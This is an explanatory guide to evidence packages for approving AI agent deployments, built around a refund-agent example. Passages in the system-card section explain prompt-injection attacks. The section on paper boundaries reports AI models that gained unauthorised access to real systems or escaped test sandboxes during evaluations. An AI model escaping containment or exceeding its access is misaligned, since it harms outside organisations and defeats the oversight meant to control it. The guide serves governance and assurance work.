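# Evidence packages for go/no-go decisions on deploying AI agents

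## What a go/no-go decision on an AI agent rests on

An AI agent is a language model with the software, tools and permissions that let it act over several steps. A language model alone takes in text and returns text. In an agent, software passes the model's output to tools such as a mail program, a customer database or a payment service, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Engineers call this software the scaffold. It consists of the instructions, memory, tool connections and control loop around the model.

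Before an agent works on real systems, someone has to decide whether to allow it. In this admission decision, they can approve the agent for a stated use, approve it with conditions, hold it until something changes, or reject it. The evidence package is the set of documents and records they base the decision on.

A developer makes a go/no-go decision when it releases an agent as a product, and an organisation makes another when it connects that product to its own accounts and customers. The organisation cannot rely on the developer's approval alone, because the developer tested the product without the organisation's data, rules and staff. Developers also publish little about their agents, so the organisation often has to produce much of the evidence itself.

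### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent would read orders and customer records, answer customers' mail, and pay refunds of up to 200 euros on its own. Larger refunds would need a human's approval. It would handle 2,000 cases a day.

At that volume, an error in one case in a hundred means 20 wrong outcomes a day, or about 600 a month. If the agent issued one refund at the limit in every case, it could pay out 400,000 euros in a day without anyone's approval. That is very unlikely on an ordinary day, but the shop should know what would stop it if something went wrong. Errors also differ in whether they can be undone. A customer wrongly denied a refund can complain and get the money later, but a reply containing another customer's address can't be taken back.

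### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a system completes correctly. Developers publish these scores for their models, but a high score alone is not enough to justify deployment.

Agents are difficult to assess partly because they act. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a technical report on assessing agents in companies, contrasts a chatbot's text, which a reader can ignore or correct, with an agent's action, which can change records, expose data or create obligations. An agent may also complete its task in an unacceptable way. If the refund agent opens a stranger's customer record, which it had no right to see, before issuing a correct refund, a benchmark that checks only the refund still counts the task as a success.

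The model's score also stays the same whatever the agent is allowed to access or change. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for preparing deployment decisions, points out that the same model can sit inside a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change operational records. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a kind of parts list for agents, similarly says that a benchmark measures behaviour on selected tasks, while a team about to connect an agent needs a description of its tools, reachable data, credentials, approvals and memory.

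Testing the whole agent instead of the model helps, but a single accuracy figure can still mislead. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case, the agent searches a patient's record, answers a question such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. The paper also reports how many of the agent's answers a clinician would have to review for the two together to reach a required level of reliability. Working alone, the systems with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, however, the GPT-5.4 system needed human review of 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for the Sonnet 5 system.

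The gap is possible because review only helps when it reaches the wrong answers. People can catch most of an agent's errors by checking a small share of its work if the errors are easy to pick out, but they have to check far more if the errors look just like correct answers. With the shop's 2,000 daily cases, the two shares would mean 784 and 592 reviews a day. At five minutes a review, the difference of 192 comes to 16 hours of staff time a day.

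Those refund figures are an illustration, since the percentages come from clinical audits. The study covers one workflow, and most of its authors work at Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation. A target of 76% would also be low for an agent that pays out money. The study does show that two agents with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision, which a shop would miss if it compared them by accuracy alone.

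Automated grading can also pass work that the people responsible for maintaining the software would reject. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites work by David Rein, who had active maintainers of software projects review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks.

A go/no-go decision cannot rest on reliability alone, however well it is measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as necessary for deployment but not sufficient. It warns that an agent can behave consistently, cope with disturbances and state its confidence accurately, and still pursue goals that its user did not intend. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) likewise treats a high behavioural score as one input to a release decision, though the paper also promotes its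 own readiness index.

### The seven documents and how they connect

The system card describes the agent, its purpose, its known limits and its system boundary, which defines what the decision covers. The version manifest lists the exact version of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the model and the wording of its instructions.

The risk register is a table of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it is, what the organisation does about it and who owns it. The risk that remains after these safeguards is the residual risk, which a named person accepts or refuses. Some risks call for fixed limits, which the organisation lists as hard constraints and stop conditions. A hard constraint is a rule, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for breaking it. A stop condition is an event or threshold, agreed in advance, that halts a run, a test or a deployment.

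The other three documents concern testing. The evaluation contract is an agreement, made before any test, on what to measure, how to grade it and what counts as passing. The test manifest records which tests the evaluators ran, on which version, and with which settings, graders and exclusions. The scorecard summarizes the results for the decision-maker.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out a similar order of work, in which a risk assessment leads to evaluation requirements and those requirements lead to test runs. The test runs produce signals such as failure rates, which lead to a decision to deploy the agent, block it, change its autonomy or send its work to human review.

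For example, suppose the shop's staff worry that the refund agent will pay a customer twice if the customer writes twice. They enter this in the risk register with an estimate of its likelihood and cost, and they add a hard constraint that the agent must never refund the same purchase a second time. Evaluators then design tests in which they repeat a request in different words, or make the payment service time out after it has paid, which may lead the agent to try again. (Cuneo and colleagues include a similar test in their example of a fictional bank.) The evaluation contract sets the number of these tests and how graders will detect a second payment. It also makes any confirmed double payment a veto failure, which blocks approval whatever the other scores. The test manifest records what the evaluators ran, and the scorecard gives the number of double payments.

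All of this has to concern one version of the agent. If the shop tests the agent in March and swaps the model in April, the March scorecard gives no direct evidence about the agent now paying refunds, even though the file may look complete.

A package is recheckable if a second person with the same file reaches the same decision or can identify where the two of them differ. Suppose the shop's operations manager approves the agent, and an auditor reading the file six months later would have refused. The auditor should be able to tell, for example, whether the manager's estimate of double payments was too low, the evaluators excluded a failed test without a good reason, or the two agree on all the facts but the auditor would not have accepted the residual risk. The auditor cannot tell this from a file that contains only a score and a signature.

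Rechecking also depends on where the records come from. Cuneo and colleagues separate an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what happened. For example, a log entry for an outgoing payment supports a claim of success only after someone has matched it to the result in the payment system. In the shop, graders who count refunds from the agent's own messages could miss the double payments they are looking for.

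A recheckable file can still be wrong. Two careful readers may agree on a package from which everyone left out the same risk.

### Two older models of deciding on a file

Organisations used a file of documents to decide whether to run a computer system long before AI agents existed. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication SP 800-37, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a senior manager called the authorizing official decides whether the security and privacy risk of running an information system is acceptable. According to NIST's web summary of this step, *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the official receives an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones.

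The plan describes the system's controls, or safeguards. Assessors check whether the controls work and record any deficiencies. The plan of action lists the tasks, resources and dates for correcting them, before or after authorization. If the system's owner repairs a control, the assessors retest it and add the new finding to the report, but they keep the original result so later readers can see that the control once failed. Only the authorizing official can accept risk, and the official may not delegate that decision. A deficiency accepted as residual risk stays on record. An approval has terms and conditions, and it either expires on a set date or continues under constant monitoring.

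Much of this transfers directly to agents, including the named person, the visible deficiencies, and the approval with conditions. Testing transfers less easily. An assessor can often determine by inspection whether a database encrypts its contents, but an agent may handle the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next, so its evaluators need repeated runs and failure rates.

In England, the clinical risk management standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the care organisations that deploy them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The health service introduced both in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018. Manufacturers must keep clinical safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The main document is the clinical safety case, a reasoned argument, backed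 by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The supporting hazard log is a running table of the ways the system could harm a patient, with the causes, existing controls and remaining risk for each.

The manufacturer and the care organisation must each carry out a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. A hospital therefore cannot rely on the supplier's evidence alone, and the same reasoning applies to the shop. A vendor can show that its refund agent follows refund rules in general, but only the shop can show that the agent follows the shop's own rules when using its order database.

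The standards have not kept up with AI. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held between January and July 2025 named AI governance among the areas missing from the standards. They also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

### The document lists of CAGE-1 and AI-GRACE

Two 2026 proposals describe what a file for agents should contain. Sure's proposal lists twelve documents. The one by Cuneo and colleagues lists nine records, which an organisation may keep in its existing systems. The table compares both lists with the seven documents. The matches are approximate because the two lists divide the material differently.

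| Document | Sure, CAGE-1 | Cuneo and colleagues, AI-GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Agent system card | Use case charter; logical design |
| Version manifest | No separate document | No separate document |
| Risk register | No separate document; the system card gives a risk level | Risk register |
| Hard constraints and stop conditions | Authority matrix; policy control map; retrieval trust map; memory governance record; tool execution register; implementation control map | Obligation register; operating envelope |
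| Evaluation contract | Evaluation scenario set | Capability requirement |
| Test manifest | Prebind assurance receipt; audit replay package | Capability fit |
| Scorecard | Assurance scorecard | No separate document; capability fit includes a rating |
| Record of the decision | Deployment decision record | Decision and gaps |
| Reuse in later cases | No separate document | Reuse record |

Half of Sure's documents set out what the agent may read, remember and do, and where software enforces those limits. The "prebind assurance receipt" records that a control checked an action before the action took effect. Cuneo and colleagues begin earlier, with the agent's purpose, the duties that apply to it, and a comparison with ordinary automation or human service. Their "operating envelope" defines which actions the agent may take and when it must ask, and "capability fit" records whether evidence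 shows that a safeguard or service is adequate. Both proposals mention versions, but neither has a separate document for them. This looks like a weakness, since a reader would have to collect the version details from several records to learn what the evaluators tested.

Both proposals ask for more evidence in some cases than in others. Sure gives an example that fits the shop, in which a support agent that summarises public help pages needs less evidence than a finance agent that can initiate refunds. Cuneo and colleagues propose a scale of independence, on which the refund agent would be "bounded autonomous" up to 200 euros and would "act with approval" above that. They want conditions for each action in such mixed cases, so the shop would have to test both routes and the limit between them, including what happens when a customer asks for 300 euros in two parts of 150.

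It is unknown how much either list improves decisions. Sure's worked cases are illustrative scenarios. Cuneo and colleagues use a fictional bank as their example and state that nobody has validated their method empirically. They suggest assessing some matched deployment cases with the new method and others with established practice, then having independent reviewers look for missed requirements and unsupported judgements. They add that a justified decision to narrow or reject a deployment should count as a useful outcome in such a study.

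## The system card and the boundary of the system

Readers of the evidence package first need to know which system the decision covers, and they look for this in the system card. Omissions in the card lead to gaps in the rest of the package. If the shop forgets to list one of the refund agent's tools, the evaluators are unlikely to test it, and nobody is likely to enter its risks in the register.

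### From model cards to system cards

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a machine-learning model and explains what it is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta widened the idea. They argued that risk arises in the whole system, from the data through the model to the finished product, so a document about the model alone leaves too much out. Meta has since published 22 system cards, many of them on the software that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, the first system card for a generative model may have been the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI published another for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed.

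Two different documents are now called system cards. A laboratory's public card describes a model at its release: what it can do, how the laboratory tested it for dangerous abilities, and which safeguards come with it. A deployer's card describes one configured agent, with its own instructions and tools, inside one organisation. The shop has to write its own card, though it can take facts about the model from the laboratory's card.

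A deployer should read a system card with care, because laboratories have to condense their findings and the result is easy to misread. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, cites OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, which gave the model's powers of persuasion a single rating of medium risk. OpenAI had rated the voice mode low, and the text mode had only "marginally" crossed from low to medium. Samadi also asks whether a published result describes the model before or after the laboratory added safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives figures with and without safeguards for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A deployer whose agent runs without those safeguards should look at the figures without them, which may be much less reassuring.

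### What developers publish about their agents

A public card for the agent, rather than its model, would give the shop a better start. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records how often developers provide such information for 30 widely used, general-purpose agents. It has 45 fields for each agent, including the models it runs on, its memory, the actions that need a user's approval, and the ways to stop it. The 30 include platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

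The researchers used only public sources and corrections that developers sent by email, and ran no experiments on the agents. At least one other team member reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but they sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including safeguards, isolation, test results, outside testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 fields in the index. Business platforms lacked the most, with no public information for 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. This is a problem for the shop, which would probably build its refund agent on a business platform.

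Only four agents had their own safety evaluations and system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The actual number may be lower. In a case study, Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with a dedicated card, and their entry for Claude Code refers to the card for the model Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents.

Despite these gaps, a developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information, and "None" when they confirmed that the thing does not exist. It also describes the products as of 31 December 2025, so developers may have published more since.

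The gaps do show that a buyer can't find the evidence in public. The shop should therefore ask the vendor for it and file the answer, including a refusal. If no evidence arrives, the shop has no basis for treating the agent as tested, even if the vendor has tested it.

### Filling in the refund agent's card

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) proposes an agent card that records what people who oversee AI in large companies said they wanted to know about their agents. Its fields include the agent's owner and developer, its abilities and level of autonomy, the tools and other agents it interacts with, and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives, but the idea for the card comes mainly from ten interviews, so it is better to treat the list as practical advice than as a tested standard. Both work for Credo AI, which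 sells software for this kind of oversight.

The shop's card would start with the agent's purpose, which is to answer refund requests for purchases from the online shop and pay the refunds due under the shop's policy. It would then list the excluded uses, such as legal complaints, suspected fraud and orders from business customers. The card also needs to say where each excluded case goes, because a customer with a legal complaint will write to the same address as everyone else. The shop could list the member of staff who takes over. Evaluators can later send the agent a legal complaint and check that it hands the case on.

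The system card records what each group of users has the authority to do. Customers write to the agent, supervisors approve large refunds, and technical staff change the agent's settings. This record helps with prompt injection, since a customer's message may contain a sentence that looks like an order from management. According to the card, customers can request refunds but cannot change the rules for granting them.

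The shop has to record what each tool permits as well as what it is for. The refund agent can read the order database and customer records, reply to customers in open cases, and return money through the payment service. Suppose the payment service issues a key that can send money to any account. The shop may intend the agent to make refunds only, but the card should list the power to pay anyone, because the agent could use that power if something went wrong. A key limited to refunds would be better.

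Agents often accidentally get more access than they need. Elsayed and Jones report that company agents usually run with the access of the person who created them. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described how a colleague without access to patient data could get it through an agent built by someone with access. In the shop, a manager might set up the refund agent under her own login, which also opens the payroll files. The agent could then read those files, and a persuasive customer might get it to reveal their contents. The shop should give the agent its own account and attach to the system card a list of that account's permissions, exported from each system.

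The entry for reachable data follows from those permissions. The agent needs one customer's record at a time, but if its account can open every record, every record is reachable. The card should also cover data that the agent's software stores while it works. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that the risk of an assistant that looks up documents often depends more on its access lists, connections and temporary storage than on the model.

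Memory needs its own entry because it can carry information from one case into another. In this example, the agent keeps each conversation until the case closes and carries nothing over from one customer to the next. If it kept general notes, it could accept one customer's claim that "refunds over Christmas need no receipt" and apply it to other customers' cases for weeks.

The refund agent also asks a courier company's agent whether parcels have arrived. The shop controls what it sends, which should be only a tracking number, but the courier's agent may pass the question to other services. The people Elsayed and Jones interviewed worried about such chains and wanted a map of them. The shop can map the chain as far as the courier and mark the rest as unknown.

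The shop should list the safeguards it has switched on. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules. For prompt-injection filtering, the card should therefore state that the filter is on and which messages it covers, not just that the platform supports it.

Approval settings can be just as misleading. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, another product in the index, actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval. The refund agent starts whenever a customer's email arrives, so the shop would need to check the approval setting for automatic runs. Otherwise, staff who see an approval box during a demonstration could assume that every large refund will trigger one.

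The last field is the owner. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company built for themselves. When the agent began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how the department would notice if it stopped working correctly and who would get the alert, and nobody knew. Levy and Berger consider an agent without an owner not ready for use. In the shop, the owner is the head of customer service, with a named deputy for holidays.

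The card can set out the main decisions in a table:

| Action | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|
| Open the order and customer record for the current case | The agent |
| Reply to the customer in that case | The agent |
| Refund up to 200 euros in total on one order | The agent |
| Refund more than that | A refund supervisor, for each payment |
| Change a customer's address or bank details | Customer service staff, without the agent |
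| Stop the agent | Anyone on duty in customer service |
| Restart the agent after a stop | The head of customer service |
| Raise the limit, add a tool or widen access | The operations manager, after a new admission decision |

A limit of "up to 200 euros" could apply per payment, per order or per customer, and the agent's software, the supervisors and the evaluators might each use a different definition. The shop has chosen to apply it to the total on one order. The last row also keeps changes to the agent's authority out of the daily routine, where a busy supervisor might approve them without much thought.

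### A card that software can check

A card like this goes out of date quickly if someone has to update it by hand. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes a machine-readable card that software fills in while the developers build and release the system. Its five authors all gave addresses at Red Hat, a software company that now publishes system cards for its own products.

The proposal starts with a schema, a formal list of the fields a card must contain and the type of value each field takes. During a build, scripts collect the values from the organisation's existing records: model details from the model registry, filter settings from the configuration files, and open problems from the issue tracker. The software assembles the card, checks it against the schema and adds a digital signature so that readers can detect tampering. It then produces a web page for people and a data file for other programs.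 The card also records the exact versions, although in this package the full list is in the version manifest.

A release pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that puts new software into use, can then check the card and stop the release. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the examples of blocking a release if the card lacks a security contact, if it lists a hazard without the status of its mitigation, or if the safeguards have gone back to an older version. The shop could add other rules, such as blocking any card with no owner or with a tool whose rights nobody has stated. The pipeline should also block cards with blank fields. "Memory: none" is a claim that someone can check, whereas an empty memory field could mean that the agent has no memory or that nobody looked.

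The card also includes a history of problems. In the paper's invented scenario, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The chatbot's developers give the hazard a number, strengthen a filter, change the chatbot's instructions, and publish a new version of the card that links these changes to that number. An auditor could then find out what the developers knew about the hazard and when they dealt with it.

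The schema would need changes before it suited an agent. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list the agent architecture as an optional component, along with the hosting platform. A refund agent's card could therefore be complete by their standard while giving little detail about how the agent works. They have published a proof of concept but report no trial of whether such cards improve decisions.

A release check can confirm that the owner field contains a name, but not that this person still works at the shop or knows they own the agent. Copying permissions directly from the payment service avoids some errors, since nobody has to remember and retype them, but the entries for the purpose, the excluded uses and the courier's hidden connections still depend on what people write down.

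### When the boundary on paper is wrong

A system card can pass every check and still describe a boundary that does not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an example from the same year. Anthropic and an outside testing company were running exercises in which Anthropic's models tried to break into fictional computer systems. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and neither company knew.

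Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them before it published its report, and neither had noticed the access. It wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

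Both reports are the company's own account, and it was still planning an independent review when it published the second. But it admits to a simple mistake, in which two organisations relied on a shared description of the boundary and neither checked it.

Anthropic recounts that in an earlier incident, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A routine check could have found the open connection in Anthropic's case, but it might well have missed OpenAI's flaw. Testing a boundary makes the claim on the card much stronger, but it can't guarantee that the boundary will hold against a capable system that tries to get past it.

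The shop can apply this by trying to break each limit on its card. A staff member could use the agent's account to try to open a payroll file, pay a refund of 201 euros without approval, and email someone with no open case. The card would record the date and result of each attempt, and mark any limit that nobody has tried to break as "asserted". Evaluators should also check that refunds in the test environment don't move real money. Before they run hundreds of trials for double payments, they should make one small test refund and confirm that nothing has left the real payment account.

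Such checks may not reach some parts of the system, particularly if a vendor hosts the agent on its own computers. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform's developer and the customer. The developer does not know every setting in which customers will use the platform, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. The vendor's hidden instructions, for example, may affect the refund agent's failures as much as anything the shop writes.

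Levy and Berger propose a way to record this honestly. They built a prototype auditor, an AI assistant that reads the available evidence about an agent and judges whether the agent is ready for use. In one of their scenarios, nobody outside the platform can inspect the agent's private configuration. The auditor labels the configuration "not externally verifiable" and lists the evidence needed to verify it. In another scenario, nobody has established whether the agent's source documents are up to date. The auditor records this as unknown rather than unverifiable, because the owner can find out by running a test.

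The prototype gave the expected answer in all six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers. They did not measure how many real faults it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. The auditor runs on a hosted platform that does not allow a full export of its configuration, so an outsider can't fully inspect the auditor either.

The labels are useful even without the software. If the vendor tells the shop that it deletes customers' messages after 30 days, and the shop cannot check this, the card should record the vendor's statement and mark the deletion as not externally verifiable. The decision-maker can then ask for an outside audit, accept the uncertainty, or rely less on the vendor's statement by withholding some of the data.

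For payments, the shop would do better to put the limit in a system it controls. It can have the payment service reject any refund from the agent's account that would take the total refunded on an order above 200 euros, unless a supervisor approves it. The shop still could not inspect the vendor's part of the agent, but it could test the limit by submitting a refund of 201 euros.

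## The version manifest, and which changes void the evidence

If a staff member tries to pay a refund of 201 euros and fails, the result shows how the refund agent behaved that day. It is evidence about next month's agent only if the agent has not changed. An unchanged product name does not establish this, because a vendor can replace the model, add a filter or reword the hidden instructions without renaming the product.

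Companies between the vendor and the buyer can also change the agent. TAIRC, in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, notes that a reseller may add moderation controls and the company connecting the product to the buyer's systems may add software that selects documents for the model. It advises buyers to keep a dated record of the configuration, which ties the vendor's general documents to the exact service under test. The version manifest serves as that record in this package.

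### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games, and an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On one day in September 2026, the organisation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on one test harness and 99.9% on another.

Those two figures come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

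| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the model at maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is still 36 percentage points. The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. In a finished agent, the scaffold would manage this memory, so the comparison applies to agents as well as to tests.

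OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The older model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after OpenAI switched on the same two features. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

Readers can easily miss a difference in harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison itself.

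Refund cases are much shorter than these games, so memory probably matters less in them. But if the vendor's demonstration preserves the agent's reasoning between a customer's messages and the shop's installation does not, a customer who writes three times might deal with an agent that has lost track of what it already decided. The shop cannot tell from the model's name whether this will happen.

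### What the manifest pins

To pin a component is to record its exact version and make sure that nobody can change it unnoticed. The refund agent has nine kinds of component to pin:

| Component | What the manifest records | A change the product name would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Provider, dated model version, hosting | The provider points the same name at a newer model |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning effort, output limit, and temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of words | Someone lowers the effort to save money |
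| System instructions | The full text, including the refund policy | A new sentence about late returns |
| Scaffold code | The identifier of the saved code version, and its software libraries | The code now repeats a payment request after a timeout |
| Tool definitions | The description of each tool that the model reads, and the version of the service behind it | "Amount" now means the order total, not the sum still refundable |
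| Retrieval index | The documents the agent can look up, and how the software divides and ranks them | Last year's returns policy is back in the index |
| Memory state | What the agent remembers when a case opens: here, nothing | Notes carry over between customers |
| Safeguards | Each filter's version, threshold and coverage | A higher threshold lets more suspicious messages through |
| Permissions | The rights of the agent's account, exported from each system | The payment key can now pay any account |

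The list needs values, not descriptions. "Current returns policy" will still look correct after someone edits the policy.

### Digests and signatures

For most of these components, the shop can use a cryptographic digest, or hash, which is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.

Before the tests, the evaluators calculate the SHA-256 digest of the agent's instruction file and enter it in the manifest. Before the agent goes live, a colleague calculates the digest again from the file on the live system. If the digests differ, the file has changed. If they match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, since nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

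The digest doesn't show how much has changed. Deleting a blank line and raising the refund limit from 200 to 2,000 euros each produce a completely different string. The shop therefore has to keep the files too, so that someone can compare them line by line.

Once the manifest is complete, the evaluators can calculate a digest of it and record that string with every test result. The digest identifies the whole recorded configuration, so an auditor who finds a different one on the scorecard knows that the results belong to a different version.

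Digests do not protect against someone who changes a file and then enters the new digest in the manifest. To detect that, the shop needs a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The head of evaluation keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who may need to check her signature. Her software calculates the digest of the manifest and uses the private key to produce the signature. A reader's software calculates the digest again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the manifest since she signed it, or if the signature was made with a different private key.

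According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a digital signature assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. This assurance depends on the signatory keeping the private key safe and on the reader having the right public key.

Neither method shows that the agent performs well. Instructions to pay every claim without checking the order still have a valid digest, and a manager can sign a manifest that leaves out a tool. A digest also covers only the file given to the software. If the live agent loads its instructions from another folder, the two digests will match even though the agent is running on different text. The shop should calculate the digests from what the running system has loaded.

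### Bills of materials for software, models and agents

Software engineers already keep inventories of this kind. The US National Security Agency describes a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a "nested inventory" of an application's ingredients. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, a company with good SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that library. US and allied agencies updated their guidance in July 2026 with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new elements include a digest for each component and the signature of the SBOM's author.

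Programs can read and exchange these inventories in two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the software-security foundation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 can describe models and datasets, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), the formal version of CycloneDX, includes a bill of materials for machine learning.

Under the G7 group's voluntary guidelines of May 2026, such an inventory should at minimum cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure and security measures, with a digest for each model and dataset. The group also considered adding the system's level of autonomy, which could help people judge the damage from a compromise. It decided against a separate element, partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently.

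This gap is serious for the refund agent, because a conventional inventory might list the software that connects it to the payment service without recording that it can pay 200 euros unsupervised. *AgentRiskBOM* refers to existing inventories for software and models, and adds a record of the agent's delegated authority, such as the data it can reach, what each tool can change and which actions need approval. It also covers logging and contacts with other agents. A field may contain "unknown". A digest can replace confidential instructions, so a buyer can tell that the instructions have changed without reading them.

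Because every entry has a fixed place and type, software can compare two versions field by field. The paper calls a change in what an agent can or may do "authority drift". It can happen without any change to the model or code, for example if someone removes an approval step or gives the agent a broader login.

The researchers described 13 open-source agents in this format, including OpenHands, AutoGPT and CrewAI. They then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool, raising the level of autonomy or disabling logging, and their software found and correctly classified all 33. Because they made each change in a field that the software compares, the result shows only that the comparison works on declared changes. The software would not detect a permission that someone widened in the payment service without updating the file.

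The paper's other comparisons need similar care. *AgentRiskBOM* covers 14 of 16 features, compared with 1 for SBOMs and 1.5 to 2 for the AI and machine learning inventories. But its authors chose the features, and most of them concern agents. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked whether each format has the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. They did not attack any agents.

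The descriptions show that seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which the paper treats as a reason to review them first, not a verdict on their safety. Most would also leave investigators with little to work from after an incident. On a 100-point scale for logs and other records, coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that answer from a collection of documents averaged 21.0.

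The paper's overall risk score is a weaker basis for a decision. When the researchers recalculated it with a second formula, the agents ranked in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", in only 46% of cases. The shop could use the format to find changes but assign risk labels in its own register.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes an inventory of skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. The inventory lists each skill's digest and declared permissions. OWASP has announced version 2.0 of its CycloneDX format for autumn 2026. According to OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, it will record both what an agent may do and what people have observed it doing. Comparing the two could help catch inaccurate declarations.

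### What nobody can fully pin

The shop cannot calculate a digest for a model that runs on the provider's computers, because it never has the file. Under the G7 guidelines, authors should enter the digest as "unknown" in that case. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes substituting a certificate in which the provider vouches that a model name belongs to a particular version of its service. The shop would still rely on the provider's word, but it would have a signed statement to cite if the model turned out to be different.

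Many providers offer both a dated version of a model and a general name that switches to each new release. The shop should use the dated version and record the version that the service returns with each answer. It should also record when the provider plans to withdraw that version, because from that day the evidence will describe a model that is no longer available.

The same model can behave differently on different machines. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the logged decisions from 99 runs of an agent whose model they hosted themselves. With identical inputs, random seeds and serving software, the model reproduced all 99. It reproduced only 2 when they changed the low-level calculation routines, and 1 when they changed the numerical precision. They did not test whether these changes made the agent more harmful, and a different action is not necessarily worse. But an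 organization that uses a model hosted by a provider cannot expect any run to repeat exactly, so it has to compare rates over many cases.

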